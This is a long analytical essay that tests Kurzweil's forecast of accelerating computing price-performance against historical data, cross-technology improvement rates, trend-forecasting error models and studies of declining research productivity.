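*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of why a single design gets harder to improve. A designer picks one component at random, draws new costs for it and for every component that depends on it, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. With a single component, each success halves the cost on average. But the chance of success falls in proportion to the cost, so the next halving takes about twice as many attempts. Progress is slower still when components depend on one another, because a change has to lower the total cost of the whole group.

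If you rewrite their result in terms of performance per unit of cost, it becomes the general equation with

φ = 1 − γ·d

where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving one of them. Both are positive, so φ is always below 1. In many industries, cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles. If each item produced counts as one attempt at improvement, this corresponds to a φ of about −2. However, the designers in this model try things at random and never acquire better tools, so it leaves out the very feedback that Kurzweil relies on.

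Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his earlier essays, writes that as a method matures, pressure builds to replace it and investors fund the search for a new one. He adds that the new method is usually already in use in some niche by the time the old one reaches its limit. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

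For such a chain to continue an exponential trend, a successor has to exist, be ready in time, and have a higher ceiling than the old method. The rate of growth depends on how often new methods arrive and how much each one raises the ceiling. If a new method arrives every twenty years and raises the ceiling a hundredfold, performance doubles about every three years on average. If new methods took forty years to arrive, or raised the ceiling only tenfold, it would double about every six.

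For growth to accelerate, either the hundredfold gains have to come at ever shorter intervals or the gains have to get larger. If a new method still arrived every twenty years, successive gains of 100, 10,000 and 100 million would double the average growth rate each time. The shape of an S-curve doesn't make either of these happen. Kurzweil has to rely on the feedback loop, in which better tools help people find the next method sooner, so the chain of S-curves adds no separate reason to expect acceleration.

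The pressure to find a successor also explains why people look for one, but not why a successor gets adopted. Supersonic airliners worked and flew much faster than ordinary jets, but they cost so much to run that airlines retired the last of them in 2003 and kept flying at the older speed. The transistor succeeded because it beat the vacuum tube on what buyers wanted, including price.

Some historical work fits Kurzweil's picture. Sandberg cites a 1975 study by Meyer and Vallee, who found that performance in fields such as power, manufacturing and typesetting had grown faster than exponentially, through a series of smaller S-curves. But they didn't expect this to last, and thought that either some gentle form of regulation or a catastrophe would end the acceleration.

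A society can also need faster innovation just to avoid a crisis. In a model of cities by the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues, which Sandberg also reviews, larger cities produce more per person and so grow faster than exponentially. They then run short of resources and collapse, unless someone finds an innovation that lifts the limit. The city is larger at the start of each cycle, so the time between innovations has to keep shrinking. The model shows how fast people would have to innovate, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

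### Whether the resources run out

Critics often expect technology's exponential growth to end as it did for rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that innovation draws on two resources he calls "relatively unbounded". One is the growing set of tools that earlier stages have produced. The other is the variety of the surroundings, which in biology means mutations and changing environments, and in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets.

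The number of possible ideas is enormous. In Jones's example, twenty steps in assembling a computer chip can be ordered in about 2 billion billion ways. Trying one order every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. But most combinations are useless. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing such a calculation, asked how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream.

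Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, modeled how inventors combine existing ideas. The Wright brothers, for instance, took the idea that a pilot must actively balance the machine from bicycles, and the idea of using the wing tips to do it from birds. In the model, a larger stock of ideas offers more combinations, and performance improves exponentially. This supports Kurzweil's claim of exponential improvement, but the growth is ordinary exponential growth, at a constant rate for each technology that ranges from 3% to 65% a year. It also continues only as long as science supplies basic new ideas to combine.

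Matter and energy set firmer limits. As Sandberg notes, even a civilization that spread at the speed of light would reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time. Exponential growth in its use of matter and energy would eventually exceed the supply within that volume. The physical limits on information storage are very distant. A one-kilogram object about a metre in size could in principle store some 10^43 bits, about a hundred doublings beyond a terabyte drive.

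Kurzweil accepts that such limits exist, but says that computing won't approach them this century and that they will become an issue within a couple of centuries. His own formula implies that they would matter sooner. Extended to 2100, it gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000, which would require every atom in the Earth to perform more than a hundred million calculations a second. Long before then, either the growth rate must stop rising or computing must reach physical limits.

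Kurzweil and his critics therefore agree that the whole chain is itself an S-curve, and disagree about how high it goes. Modis, whose milestones fit a single logistic curve, puts the middle of it at about the present. Sandberg gives a possible reason for a lower ceiling than physics would set. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge follows

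dX/dt = r·(K − X)·X

where X is what people know, K is all there is to know and r is a constant. He also cites D. J. LePoire, who grouped the major results of physics into subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics and fitted an overall S-curve centred on 1925. By that reckoning physics has been slowing down for a century. But LePoire assumed from the start that the overall curve was an S, so his fit can't show that it is one.

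The ceiling is hard to detect from past growth. In Sandberg's equation, the growth rate is proportional to the share of knowledge still undiscovered. When people know 1% of what there is to know, the growth rate has fallen by only 1%, too little to notice, even though knowledge can double fewer than seven more times before reaching the ceiling.

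## Computing power per dollar: the forecast and the record

Computing is the best place to test Kurzweil's thesis because the record covers more than a century, people broadly agree on the unit, and the formula Kurzweil fitted to that record in 2001 gives a definite number for every later year.

### The chart and the formula

The chart of 49 machines in Kurzweil's 2001 essay starts with the tabulators that counted the 1890 US census. Later machines used relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and from about 1958 integrated circuits, which pack many transistors onto one chip. Kurzweil treats these as five paradigms, each taking over as the one before it reached its limits.

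Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms, the integrated circuit. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and a decade later he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil points out that computing was already getting cheaper before chips existed, and he infers that it will keep getting cheaper after engineers can no longer shrink transistors.

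In the formula he fitted to the chart, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. By this formula, $1,000 buys about 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) calculations per second in 2000, 10^16 in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026. The doubling time falls from three years in 1925 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 10.5 months in 2026.

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the speed of a brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By the formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in 2023 and the equivalent of 10 billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, in 2049. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects personal computers to match one brain "by around 2020". He adds that a machine this fast would still need the right software to be intelligent.

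### What $1,000 buys

A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses for each number. Graphics software mostly uses 32. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and recent chips handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers many times faster than 32-bit ones. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, so speeds with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers are the fairest test of his forecasts.

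Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. In 2026 it cost at least $5,000, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. At $5,000, the card provides 2.1 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000, about 5,000 times less than the formula gives. The card is 16 times faster on 4-bit numbers, which reduces the shortfall to about 300-fold.

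Chips for AI data centres fall short of the forecast by a similar factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, compares chips by multiplying their peak speed by the number of bits in each number they process. Its figures imply that $1,000 spent on Nvidia's GB300, the AI chip on which buyers spent the most at the end of 2025, bought about 3.6 × 10^14 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is about 1/300 of what the formula predicted for that date, and a level it predicted for 2018.

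Part of the gap comes from a shortage. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, and Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, linked the high prices that summer to the rising cost of memory. At the RTX 5090's 2025 launch price of $2,000, the shortfalls would be two and a half times smaller. In Kurzweil's equations, spending more on computing makes each dollar buy more, but when factories can't keep up with demand, higher spending can temporarily make each dollar buy less.

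The forecast was already far too high before the shortage. The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), which defends the formula's kind of growth, cites AMD's RX 7600 as a sign that the trend still held in 2023. The card cost $270 and performed 21 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is about 1/130 of the formula's value, although the card looks close to the curve on a chart that covers more than a century of growth. Kurzweil's own figure for a recent Google machine is 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, about 1/80 of the formula's value for 2023.

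### Computing costs since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) used 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, compared with the 49 famous machines Kurzweil chose. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper and estimated the cost of a standard calculation, including running costs as well as the price of the machine. He estimated that this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

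Nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War. The best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

Nordhaus's figures conflict with Kurzweil's chart, on which computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus warns that his pre-1945 figures may contain large errors. But if they are roughly right, much of the upward bend in Kurzweil's curve comes from a single jump in the 1940s, when electronics replaced mechanical calculators.

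Nordhaus finds some acceleration after World War II. His rates imply that computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that. Growth was slow in the decade after 1975 and fastest in the decade after 1985. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reviews other data that also show a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s and a surge afterwards. Kurzweil drew his chart in 2001, after the fastest fifteen years on record, so it was reasonable for him to conclude that the pace was rising.

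### The slowdown after 2000

For decades, each generation of smaller transistors also used less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without it overheating. This stopped working around 2004, and clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) stalled. Kurzweil's 2005 book charts clock speeds continuing the old trend to 2016. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, points out that he had relied on a 2002 industry projection and that actual speeds fell well short of it.

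Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They found that the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary processors doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 3.4 years over the next decade. After 2015 the average doubling time was more than 20 years, but this overstates the slowdown because it averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose. On the two that measure how much work a processor gets through in total, the doubling time was six or seven years. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in computing as a whole to the mid-2010s, but by their figures the rate of improvement for ordinary processors had already halved after 2005.

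Graphics processors (GPUs) did better because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. But Coyle and Hampton found that the doubling time for GPUs also lengthened, from 2.1 years to 3.7.

The most recent data are more favourable to Kurzweil. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth may not have sped up, however, because that interval includes the earlier estimate of about 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

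The table compares the record with the doubling times that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Formula (years) | Record (years) | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
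| 2006–2015, GPUs | 1.1 | 2.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022, GPUs | 1.0 | 3.7 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025, AI chips | 0.9 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

These studies measure speed and cost in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The formula roughly matches the total gain from 1945 to 2006, implying a gain of about 10^11.5, while Nordhaus's rates imply slightly more. But the recorded doubling times rise and fall instead of shrinking steadily as they do in the formula, and since 2006 they have been about two to four times as long as the formula's.

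The 2023 blog post argues that such short trends mislead because each captures only one paradigm, and progress within every paradigm levels off before the next takes over. On this view, a new kind of hardware could bring computing back to the curve, with a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold under an ordinary exponential. The post adds that anyone who had extrapolated an ordinary exponential over the past century would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin.

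Nordhaus's figures contradict this. Extending the 1955–1965 trend would have overestimated the gains in each of the next two decades, and extending the 1985–1995 trend would have overestimated them in the decade after. A former chip designer who read the post calculated that the hundredfold gain in performance per dollar that began in 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one that ended with the RX 7600 took eleven. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the formula predicted a gain of about eightfold, but the performance per dollar that Epoch AI tracks grew by a factor of 2.5.

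### Kurzweil's newer figures

Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. He puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months, which is consistent with that increase, since 11,200-fold is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years. The formula predicted an increase of about 220,000-fold over the same period.

Doubling every 16 months is faster than the earlier pace in Kurzweil's record. He gives a gain of 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, which is a doubling every 18 months. *The Prophet*, a New Republic article about the book, puts the gain over the whole 80 years or so at 20 quadrillion-fold. Excluding the years since 2005, computing power per dollar doubled every 18 to 20 months on average.

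By his own numbers, the doubling time has shortened by a few months since the period before 2005, whereas the formula predicted a fall from 20 months to 12. Some of this small speed-up may come from the switch to narrower numbers. The straight line he now describes fits these figures much better than the formula does.

### What followed the fifth paradigm

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Transistor counts have kept rising since then. Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 had 15 billion transistors and its Blackwell chip of 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. But Blackwell is two joined pieces of silicon, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print, so smaller transistors account for only part of the increase. The industry has also needed far more researchers to keep the trend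 going.

Kurzweil credited Moore's law with quadrupling computing power every two years, because smaller transistors were faster and more of them fit on a chip. The gain in speed largely ended around 2004, fifteen years before his date of 2019.

For the sixth paradigm, he favoured three-dimensional circuits made of nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He thought a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. Nobody sells such computers, and computers still use silicon chips. He had also listed three-dimensional silicon as a possibility, and manufacturers now stack memory chips beside the processor.

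Stacking mostly helps to keep the processor supplied with data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory capacity and the speed at which chips can read it doubled about every four years, while calculating speed doubled every 2.3 years. A processor that waits for data runs below its advertised speed, so the peak speeds used in these comparisons overstate the actual performance of recent chips.

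Two other changes did more to keep computing power per dollar on trend. One was parallel hardware. In the Edge interview from the early 2000s, Kurzweil predicted that within fifteen or twenty years computers would be massively parallel and based on biologically inspired models, which fairly describes a GPU running a neural network.

The other change was lower precision. Epoch AI found that chip speed at a fixed number width has doubled about every 2.3 years, and narrower formats and specialized circuits have added to that. The GB300 performs about 80 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, nearly 200 times as many. Kurzweil's allowance of at least 100-fold for neural-network calculations was therefore a good guess. But engineers can't repeat this gain many times, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave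 a single bit.

Spending on AI chips also rose, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Buyers spent 16 times as much and got two and a half times the performance per dollar, so they bought about 40 times as much computing power. Most of the growth in the computing power available for AI therefore came from larger budgets, which a chart of performance per dollar does not show.

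Large budgets also help explain why Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers did better. He expected one to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2010, and the fastest machines did so in 2012 by theoretical speed and in 2013 by measured speed.

### Whether a miss costs only a few years

Kurzweil argued that errors of this kind would not move his dates far, even if his estimate of the brain were wrong by several powers of ten. When computing power doubles every year or so, a mistake by a constant factor moves a date by only a few years. He put the shift from a factor of 100 at about six years in 2001 and less later on.

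The arithmetic is right if computing follows the formula. At the doubling time Epoch AI observed, however, a hundredfold increase in computing power per dollar takes about eleven years, with a range of nine to fifteen. If the starting point is the number of 4-bit operations that $1,000 spent on the GB300 bought at the end of 2025, $1,000 would match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain in about 2036, with a confidence interval of 2034 to 2039. That is twelve years later than the formula's date.

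The slower pace also makes the forecast date depend more on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A reader of the 2023 post thought 200 calculations per second per connection was much too high and suggested fewer than ten. At ten, matching the brain would take only 10^15 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy in about 2028. An estimate ten times higher than Kurzweil's would move the date from 2036 to about 2041.

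By 2005, Kurzweil had slowed his schedule. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes, while the formula gives 2026. At the observed pace, even the later date is several years too early. The slower pace also affects his forecast of a singularity in 2045, because he chose that date by comparing the computing power that people will manufacture in a year with that of all human brains.

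His defence also assumes that the error stays the same size. It would if he had misjudged only the starting point or the capacity of the brain, but he also got the growth rate wrong, so the gap keeps widening. The formula now has computing power per dollar doubling every ten and a half months, while for AI chips it doubles every 1.7 years, so the shortfall doubles about every 1.8 years. By the formula, $1,000 buys computing power equal to all human brains in 2049. At the observed pace it would do so in about 2092, a delay of more than forty years, compared with twelve for a single brain.

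## How fast other technologies improve

Kurzweil applies his law to all of technology, so it matters whether computing is typical. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) gathered performance records for 28 technologies. All of them closely followed an exponential trend, but annual improvement ranged from about 3% to 65%. In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) released the data and added hybrid corn and permanent magnets. The table shows ten of the 30 technologies.

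| Technology | Measure | Years covered | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65% | 1.1 |
| Wireless | data rate | 1970–2009 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 1.9 |
| DNA sequencing | base pairs read per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29% | 2.4 |
| Aircraft | passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 12% | 5.7 |
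| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7.3 |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 10 |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 6% | 12 |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | yield per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 58 |

Thirteen of the thirty technologies improve by 24% a year or more, and the other seventeen by less than 16%. Most of the faster group store, send, process or capture information, as hard disks and medical scanners do. The rest of that group are closely tied to electronics. LEDs, for example, are semiconductors.

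Prices show the same split. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiled the costs of 66 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing became cheaper by at least 36% a year. None of the other 61 became cheaper by more than 12% a year, and nuclear electricity in the United States became more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about the same as it did in 1890.

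A good exponential fit is a weak test of whether growth rates are rising. Where the record was long enough, the researchers used only data from after 1976, and a small speed-up would be hard to detect over thirty years. In the formula Kurzweil fitted to computing, the growth rate rises by about 40% in that time. A growth rate that doubled every decade would rise eightfold over the same period, which would be easy to detect.

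The aircraft figure shows another weakness, because the series ends in 1975 and the 12% describes only the decades when airliners were getting much bigger and faster. If that rate had continued, the best airliner of 2025 would have scored about 450 times as high as the best of 1975. Today's airliners fly no faster than the jets of 1975, and the largest carry fewer than twice as many people as the largest did then.

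### Estimates for nearly all patented technologies

Technologies with long performance records account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated improvement rates for nearly all the rest. They sorted about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields, using the overlaps between the US and international classification systems. They measured each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations linking other patents.

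Among the thirty measured technologies, those with more central patents improved faster. The correlation between average centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate was 0.8. This may be because central patents belong to fields that draw on advances made elsewhere. Singh and his co-authors fitted a formula to these thirty technologies and used it to estimate the improvement rate of every field.

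The average estimate was 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it. More than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 fields, or about 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year estimated for chips. They include 106 of the 174 fields in computing and communications (about 61%), compared with 6% of all other fields. Candles, coat hangers and hammocks are among the slowest, at about 3% a year.

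A count of fields gives a small field such as hammocks the same weight as semiconductors. The fifty largest fields contain 39% of all patents, and 19 of those fields improve faster than chips. Inventors therefore work in fast-improving fields more than the 11% figure suggests.

The individual estimates are rough. The highest is 229% a year, for network management software, but the fastest technology used to fit the formula improved by only 65% a year. A similar formula in Triulzi and Magee's data gives 102% for electronic computation and 12% for DNA sequencing, when the actual rates were 33% and 29%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives revised figures, with a different field at the top, at 216%, and chips at 42%. The division between fast and slow fields is more reliable than any single rate. Each field has one rate for the whole period, so the estimates can't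 show whether improvement accelerated.

### Evidence that growth rates have risen

The best statistical evidence for acceleration comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied six series: the amount of information people could store in a given volume, the speed at which they could send it, the speed at which they could calculate, and the cost of each. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, and the storage data begin with punch cards. The researchers kept only the points that broke a previous record, and fitted

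y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ (lambda) are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so a constant growth rate did not fit.

Nagy and his colleagues then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials joined at a single change of pace. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra constants. The two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

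This supports Kurzweil's claim that information technology improved faster late in the twentieth century than early in it. But his argument also requires the growth rate to keep rising. A single past speed-up, such as the jump that Nordhaus found in computing around the Second World War, would explain the data about as well. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they miss most of the later slowdown in computing, and they cover only information technology. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, a blog post about similar series for energy technologies, finds that some were levelling off but that there had been no general slowdown since the 1970s.

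### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong a forecast is likely to be if it simply extends a past trend. They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + a random shock

Here μ (mu) is the average yearly change, or drift. If costs instead varied around a fixed line, a bad year would have no lasting effect. In a random walk, next year's change starts from wherever the cost is now, so shocks accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from a limited number of past years, and any mistake in it matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The expected squared error after τ years therefore grows roughly in proportion to

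τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the mistake in the drift. The second becomes the larger one when the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with prices falling about 10% a year and typical shocks of 15%. Their full formula, which allows for good and bad years coming in runs, gives these forecasts:

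| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's price | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 9% to about 155% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.007% to 67% |

After ten years, the actual price could easily be four times higher or lower than the central forecast, and after fifty years, a hundred times higher or lower. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, which gives a central forecast of about $0.27 for 2024. By then Chinese factories were selling panels for about $0.10 per watt, which is still within the 95% range.

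Kurzweil's point that a large error moves a date by only a few years holds better for technologies that improve quickly. For transistors, the formula gives a range of about 1,200-fold in either direction after fifty years, which is about 14 years early or late at the pace transistors were improving. For solar panels, the same calculation gives about 46 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the 53 technologies that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years from various past dates, using only earlier data, and the errors grew about as the formula predicted. The fifty-year figures go well beyond the twenty years they tested.

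Two of Farmer and Lafond's results count against a general acceleration. Using more years of past data made their forecasts more accurate, but if growth rates had changed much, the older data would have made them less accurate. In the longer forecasts, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted, whereas rising growth rates would have made it faster. This second result is weaker because few of the records were long enough for these forecasts. Farmer and Lafond accept that progress in computing has sped up over longer periods, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for fifty years or less.

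### Why rates differ

Some technologies may improve more slowly than others because their parts interfere with one another more. In the simplest version of the trial-and-error model by McNerney and colleagues, halving a design's cost makes the next attempt to lower it half as likely to succeed if each change affects one part, and one-eighth as likely if each change affects three.

Basnet and Magee add this effect to their model of inventors combining ideas, and assume that all technologies draw on the same growing stock. The result is

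rate of improvement = A × K / d

where K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, d is the number of parts that a typical change affects, and A measures how strongly performance depends on a design variable such as size. If A is 1 and the stock grows 12% a year, a technology with a d of 1 improves by 12% a year, and one with a d of 4 by 3%.

Chips have a low d because they handle information at very low power, so engineers can design the parts to have little effect on one another. An engine has to pass large amounts of power from part to part, which creates heat and vibration. Its designers also have to save weight, often by making one part do several jobs, so a change that helps with one job can harm another.

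In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested this idea on 27 technologies. They counted words such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome" in the 100 most-cited patents for each, as a sign of parts interfering with one another. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, which means the word counts account for about a third of the variation in rates. Aircraft had the highest count. Superconductors had one of the lowest but improved by less than 10% a year, so interactions can't be the whole explanation. Counting words is also a crude measure, and Basnet and Magee had to leave out DNA sequencing because chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

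If this model is right, Kurzweil's general acceleration would appear as a rise in K. Improvement in every technology, including engines and batteries, would then speed up by the same proportion. The steady trends in Triulzi and Magee's data make a large speed-up since the 1970s unlikely, though they can't rule out a small one.

The evidence is also less favourable to Kurzweil's other feedback loop, in which success attracts money and money speeds up progress. Singh and co-authors found that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explained only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products, including cars and personal computers, and found that the underlying technologies did not improve more slowly after sales growth slowed.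 But comparing fields doesn't show how extra money would affect progress within a single field.

### When a field becomes an information technology

Kurzweil responds to the slow cases by arguing that a field speeds up once it becomes an information technology. MIRI quotes a similar claim from a popular book, that almost every part of medicine is now an information technology and "therefore on an exponential trajectory". Batteries have improved exponentially too, at about 7% a year, although *The Second Machine Age*, which MIRI also quotes, says they have not, because they are chemical devices. The difference is that information technologies usually improve faster.

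Sending recorded music is a good example of the change Kurzweil describes. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, compared the cost of posting a CD with the cost of sending the same music over the internet. The first depends on postage, and the second on data transmission and compression, which were improving quickly. People began to switch once sending music online cost about as much as posting it. They could do so because they needed only the recording, not the disc.

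DNA sequencing also seems to fit, since it turns a molecule into data, but its rapid improvement was temporary. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007. By late 2015, after new machines arrived that read many fragments at once, it was about $1,200. Over those eight years it halved about every eight months, much faster than computing costs. The next halving took more than five years, and the cost was still about $500 in 2022. This slowdown came well after sequencing had become an information technology.

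In other fields, only part of the work becomes digital. Singh and colleagues estimate that software for controlling engines improves by 176% a year, while engines themselves improve by 14%. If a digital step makes up a third of the cost of something, making that step free cuts the total by a third, after which improving the step can't reduce the cost any further. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, the parts that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost.

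In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, computing, DNA sequencing and the automated testing of chemicals had become far cheaper. The decline levelled off after about 2010. Researchers can use computers to find promising molecules much faster, but they still have to give the drugs to patients and wait to see what happens.

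## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The decline in new drugs per billion dollars is a fall in research productivity, the improvement a field gets from a given amount of research. If each advance makes the next one easier, as Kurzweil argues, research productivity should at least hold steady. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known test of this idea, found large declines in research productivity in each of the areas it covered, which were computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy.

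They start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If growth stays at 2% a year while research effort doubles, research productivity has halved. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less able researchers, who usually earn less.

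The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year if compounded continuously. Over the same period, research effort by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Because the pace of doubling held steady, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

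Bloom and colleagues compared yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection, and found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year. It fell at a similar rate in medicine, where they measured progress by the drop in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded companies in their sample, by an average of about 10% a year.

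For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, research effort rose 23-fold while this growth rate fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that pace it halves every 13 or 14 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

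The economy-wide figure is also a test of Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. Bloom and his colleagues considered such a chain, with steam power giving way to electricity, then the combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing. If new fields fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity would be stable across the economy even while it fell in every field, but it fell across the economy too.

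### What the figures imply for φ

Kurzweil's model needs φ, the exponent for the effect of existing technology on research, to be 1. The data give a direct estimate:

φ = 1 − (yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology)

For chips, φ is 1 − 6.8/35, or about 0.8. For the US economy, where total factor productivity grows at about 1.7% a year, it is 1 − 5.1/1.7, or −2. Jones gives both values. Crop yields grow by only 1% or 2% a year, so a 5% fall in research productivity implies a φ between −1.5 and −4.

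Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet φ is much higher for chips because they improved about twenty times as fast. If φ is 0.8, each doubling of the level of technology takes 15% more effort than the one before to achieve in the same time, while if φ is −2, it takes eight times as much.

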